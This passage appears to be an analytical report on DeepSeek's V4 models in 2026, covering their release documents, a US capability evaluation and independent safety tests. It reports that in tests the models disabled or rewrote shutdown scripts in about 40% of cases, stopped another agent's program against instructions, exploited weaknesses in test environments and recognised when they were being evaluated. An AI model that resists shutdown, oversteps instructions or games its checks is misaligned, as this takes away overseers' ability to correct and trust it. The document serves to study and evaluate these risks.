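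DeepSeek (2026) published a matching document for V4 on April 27, 2026, three days after that model's release. Its "updated date", April 24, again falls before the publication date, which makes it more likely that DeepSeek uses "updated" for the day it finished the text. The two documents have nearly the same fields, and their text on intended uses and data is identical apart from the model's name. These passages are evidently company boilerplate, so they cannot show what data DeepSeek used for either model. In late April, the Transparency page listed only V3.2 and V4, not R1, V3.1 or any other earlier release.

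## V4 and the first commissioned risk assessment (April to November 2026)

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next generation of models, on April 24, 2026, with a technical report of more than 50 pages that contains no safety evaluation. Seven months later, Concordia AI published a risk assessment, which DeepSeek had paid for, of V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models. In between, the US government measured V4-Pro's abilities, and a Chinese safety group tested how a smaller successor behaved as an agent.

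### The V4 preview report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the new architecture in enough detail for another laboratory to copy much of it. V4 accepts up to a million tokens of input, about eight times V3.2's limit. To reduce the computation this requires, DeepSeek alternated two kinds of attention layer. The first compresses every four tokens into one entry and then selects the most relevant entries (1,024 in V4-Pro), as V3.2 selected single tokens. The second compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. With a million tokens of input, the first kind selects from about 250,000 entries, and the second uses about 8,000. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token at this length.

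DeepSeek also disclosed problems in training. V3's pre-training had no irrecoverable loss spikes, but V4's ran into "notable instability challenges", and restoring an earlier version of the model did not stop the spikes from coming back. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It remedied the problem by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights and by capping certain intermediate values at 10. It said it does not fully understand why either works.

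In post-training, DeepSeek again trained a specialist model for each field, but replaced the final round of reinforcement learning with a method called on-policy distillation. The final model writes an answer, each relevant specialist supplies its own probabilities for every token in it, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the specialist's. The quantity that training reduces is:

*L*(θ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *D*(π_θ ‖ π_*i*)

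Here π_θ is the final model, π_*i* is specialist number *i*, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and *w*ᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists and named mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following as examples, but it did not publish the full list or the weights. At this stage, the model can learn to refuse dangerous requests only from a specialist that refuses them, so the full list would have been useful evidence about safety training.

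V4 itself used rubrics to grade answers that no fixed rule could check. DeepSeek had not identified the grader for V3.2. It did not publish the rubrics for V4, so it remains unclear whether a refusal earns a good grade.

The report gives much less detail about data. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, more than twice V3's total. It started from V3's data and added more languages, records of agent work, and long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. It gave no proportions and named no sources. It described a filter that removes mass-produced web text, but to protect the model's quality, not to remove dangerous knowledge. In a table comparing V4-Pro with Claude models on coding, DeepSeek noted that it had included external models "strictly for evaluation purposes". The note may be a reply to Anthropic's accusation of distillation two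 months earlier, though it refers only to that comparison.

DeepSeek published neither GPU hours nor a total for training compute. It tested one of its techniques for speeding up the models on both Nvidia and Huawei processors, but did not disclose which it had used for training. The usual formula gives a rough total for V4-Pro's pre-training:

6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

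That is nearly three times the figure for V3 and only 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula leaves out attention and post-training, and V3.2's post-training alone used more than 10% as much compute as its pre-training. V4-Pro therefore very probably passed the threshold, which none of the 2025 models seems to have reached.

The report compares V4-Pro with five other models on 22 measures of capability. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. It also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding. Of these, 52% said the model was ready to be their main coding model, and fewer than 9% said it was not.

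None of the report's six sections is about safety, and none of its benchmarks measures refusals or resistance to misuse. The limitations DeepSeek acknowledged are the model's complicated architecture and the company's own poor understanding of the two remedies for instability. In its news note for the preview, DeepSeek reaffirmed its "ultimate goal of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) but did not mention safety.

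### CAISI's measure of V4-Pro's abilities

CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4-Pro on May 1, a week after the preview. In 2025 it had taken between 40 and 253 days to publish results on DeepSeek's models. The V4-Pro evaluation covered only capability and cost, with no tests of hijacking, jailbreaks or political slant.

CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. It combined the scores with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

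*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
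| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| **Overall rating, nine tests** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but CAISI rated it close to GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

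DeepSeek's own results suggested a smaller gap, seemingly mainly because of the choice of tests. V4-Pro did well in mathematics and science, where many models now score above 90%, but fell further behind on the private programming test and the hacking exercises. CAISI did not suggest that DeepSeek had misreported its scores. It reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to confirm that it was running the model correctly.

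The hacking score is the most relevant to misuse. CAISI estimated it from part of the test, and it matches GPT-5.4 mini's score, a small model that OpenAI already offered. This gives some support to the view that releasing V4-Pro added little danger. But GPT-5.4 mini runs under OpenAI's supervision, so the same ability may have been new in a model that anyone could download.

### The short notes return

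DeepSeek replaced the V4-Pro preview with a finished version in August and documented it much as it had its 2025 updates. On August 12, Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the model was already available through the API without any obvious announcement page. DeepSeek (2026) published its news note on August 13.

| Question | V4 preview report, April | V4-Pro news note, August |
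|---|---|---|
| Architecture and method | Detailed, with formulas and settings | Nothing on training |
| Training data | Token totals and broad categories | Nothing |
| Compute | No total | Nothing |
| Capability results | 22 measures, against five models | "Major Agent upgrades", with no scores |
| Safety tests or risk assessment | None | None |

The note consists of a few lines on agents, levels of reasoning effort, compatibility with an OpenAI interface, and prices. DeepSeek said that off-peak rates would be 50% lower than peak rates but did not mention that both were going up. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) gives the old and new prices, which show that even off-peak output would cost more than twice as much as before.

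The model card has more on capability. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI, first describes the new version as having the preview's structure plus a module for speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by drafting several tokens ahead for it to check. A benchmark table then compares the model with seven others.

V4-Flash-0731, an update to the smaller model, received even less attention. Willison mentions that DeepSeek published the weights in July, but the company's index of news posts has no entry for the update.

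DeepSeek had therefore returned to its 2025 pattern of publishing a long report for a new architecture and short texts for the versions built on it. The August news note did not mention a change that would have reflected well on the company. Concordia AI later found the finished V4-Pro much safer than the preview, and DeepSeek has not explained what produced the improvement.

### Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1-Flash-1017

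DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10 and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on October 17. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how the update behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported the results on October 28.

Fangcun AI found that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It was less reliable when something threatened to interrupt its work. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In another test, which involved a long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with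 that program.

The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model's resistance to shutdown depends on its instructions. Fangcun AI's explanation is that the "drive to finish the job can still override caution". If so, a company that runs the model can prevent most of this behavior by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, provided it knows that the sentence is necessary. The incident with the other agent's program is harder to explain this way, because the model broke an explicit instruction.

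Fangcun AI received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and used the public API. It ran its tests between October 4 and October 25. The model came out on October 17, so the earliest tests were probably of older models for comparison. Fangcun AI warned that the model often appeared to recognize that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

According to Fangcun AI, this model was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after its release, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on slightly fewer tokens than that.

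### How Concordia AI tested V4-Pro

The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned covers the August version of V4-Pro. Concordia AI published it on November 26, along with the terms of the work. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

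The 84-page assessment consists of 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measure what the model can do, thirteen how it tends to behave, and seven how well its safeguards withstand attack. The evaluations cover five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with the April preview, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

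Concordia AI ran the tests through an API, as a customer would, without access to the model's internal workings. It tested V4-Pro with and without guardrails, which are protections added around the model, such as DeepSeek's risk control system for R1. It also checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, and searched the test logs for signs of distorted results, such as refusals in capability tests, which can make a model look less able than it is.

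### What Concordia AI found

V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas. Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse in cyberattacks and biology.

| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
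| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and could make some laboratory work with dangerous uses easier to understand |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the best models tested about hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Worse than the preview at manipulating people covertly; declines to persuade people on harmful topics more often than the preview, but less often than the other models |
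| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

Le Monde Informatique cautions that the biological findings do not show that V4-Pro could help with every stage of developing a weapon. On cyberattacks, it reports that the model performed worst on long, complex operations with many steps.

In Concordia AI's shutdown tests, V4-Pro without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The first figure is very close to Fangcun AI's 39%, but the two groups tested different models, and the match may be a coincidence. Fangcun AI also got its lower figure, 2%, by changing the instructions rather than by adding protections around the model, as Concordia AI did.

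Concordia AI urged caution about the 40% because V4-Pro frequently showed signs of recognizing some well-known tests, including the shutdown test. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which would make 40% too low. It may also treat the test as a puzzle with no real consequences and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in ordinary work, which would make 40% too high. The finding shows that the model can resist shutdown and sometimes does, but not how often this would happen in a real company's systems.

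V4-Pro also tended to look for shortcuts in the tests, by searching for the answers directly or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia AI found few cases where this worked but considered the tendency worth watching. Businesses that use V4-Pro as an agent also have reason to watch for it, because a coding agent could take similar shortcuts to make faulty work look finished.

V4-Pro's safeguards became much weaker under deliberate attack in every area. Guardrails restored part of the lost protection, most of all in biology. The US research group FAR.AI had earlier reached a similar conclusion, calling the model's built-in safeguards brittle (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek pays for outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape*).

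V4-Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models when it ran with guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them, as R1 had in DeepSeek's own tests. People who download V4-Pro have to add their own guardrails. DeepSeek may have made that easier on November 13, when it released a set of interfaces for building chatbots that includes one labeled "model safety".

Concordia AI concluded that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk in use. A model that knows less about biology than its rivals could still give an attacker more help if it answers questions that they refuse. This conclusion answers the argument that DeepSeek's models lag too far behind to be dangerous, and it is better supported than any answer critics of V3.2 could give in December 2025, when they had no comparable tests of that model.

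### What the assessment adds and lacks

This is the first published risk assessment of a DeepSeek model to have the company's backing. The R1 safety report dealt mainly with offensive or illegal answers. This assessment covers hacking, weapons-related knowledge and self-replication, which are close to the subjects DeepSeek had reportedly tested in private in 2025. It also compares two versions of one model and shows that an update can change safety substantially without changing the architecture.

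DeepSeek paid for the assessment, which is a weakness because an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to please its client. The terms ruled out the most direct forms of influence, and Concordia AI published results unfavorable to DeepSeek, including the shutdown figure. However, DeepSeek still chose the evaluator and decided when to hire it.

The timing limits the assessment's value more. Concordia AI published it 105 days after the August release and 216 days after the preview, so its findings could not affect DeepSeek's decision to publish either set of weights. The assessment also does not cover V4.1-Flash-1017, which had been out for 40 days by then. A Chinese company can arrange earlier testing. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before its November release.

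DeepSeek's cooperation does not appear to have given Concordia AI much extra access. Concordia AI could have run tests through an API without DeepSeek's agreement, as Fangcun AI did. With training records and intermediate versions of the model, it could have investigated why the August version was safer than the preview, or when the resistance to shutdown first appeared.

API tests also cannot show what an attacker could do by retraining the downloaded weights. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss before releasing it. Removing the guardrails is a milder test, because the model keeps any refusals it learned in training. For an open-weight model, the lack of a retraining test is probably the assessment's largest technical gap.

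Although Concordia AI could assess the risk, only DeepSeek could decide how much was acceptable. It has not published a threshold that would have led it to delay V4-Pro or keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

### Press coverage and DeepSeek's silence

Much of the press coverage followed a South China Morning Post article of November 28 and concentrated on loss of control. The headlines of Stan's article, Europa Press' *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* (2026) and Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026) all present the assessment as a test of whether V4-Pro could escape human control. Loss of control was one of five areas assessed, and another area concerned Concordia AI more. Le Monde Informatique focused more on the weak safeguards and what they mean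 for companies that run the model on their own servers, which is the more practical question for most users.

DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment. Its news index has no entry on the assessment, and there is no public sign that it has published the findings itself, answered them or promised any changes. Concordia AI gave the public explanation of the arrangement. Its senior manager for safety and governance, Cheng Yuan, told the newspaper that third parties' independence is "key in raising trust in evaluation results".

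DeepSeek has not publicly said why it commissioned the assessment. It may have been responding to European law, since V4-Pro probably passed the compute threshold for systemic risk. The assessment has "Systemic Risk" in its title, and its five areas nearly match those that the EU's Code of Practice lists for developers of such models to examine. DeepSeek may also have been following other Chinese developers, as Tencent's tests suggest that outside evaluation is becoming more acceptable in China. In 2025, Sarah Sun had attributed Chinese companies' silence to fear of how regulators and investors would react. DeepSeek's decision to pay for findings it could not veto suggests that this fear had weakened or that something else outweighed it.
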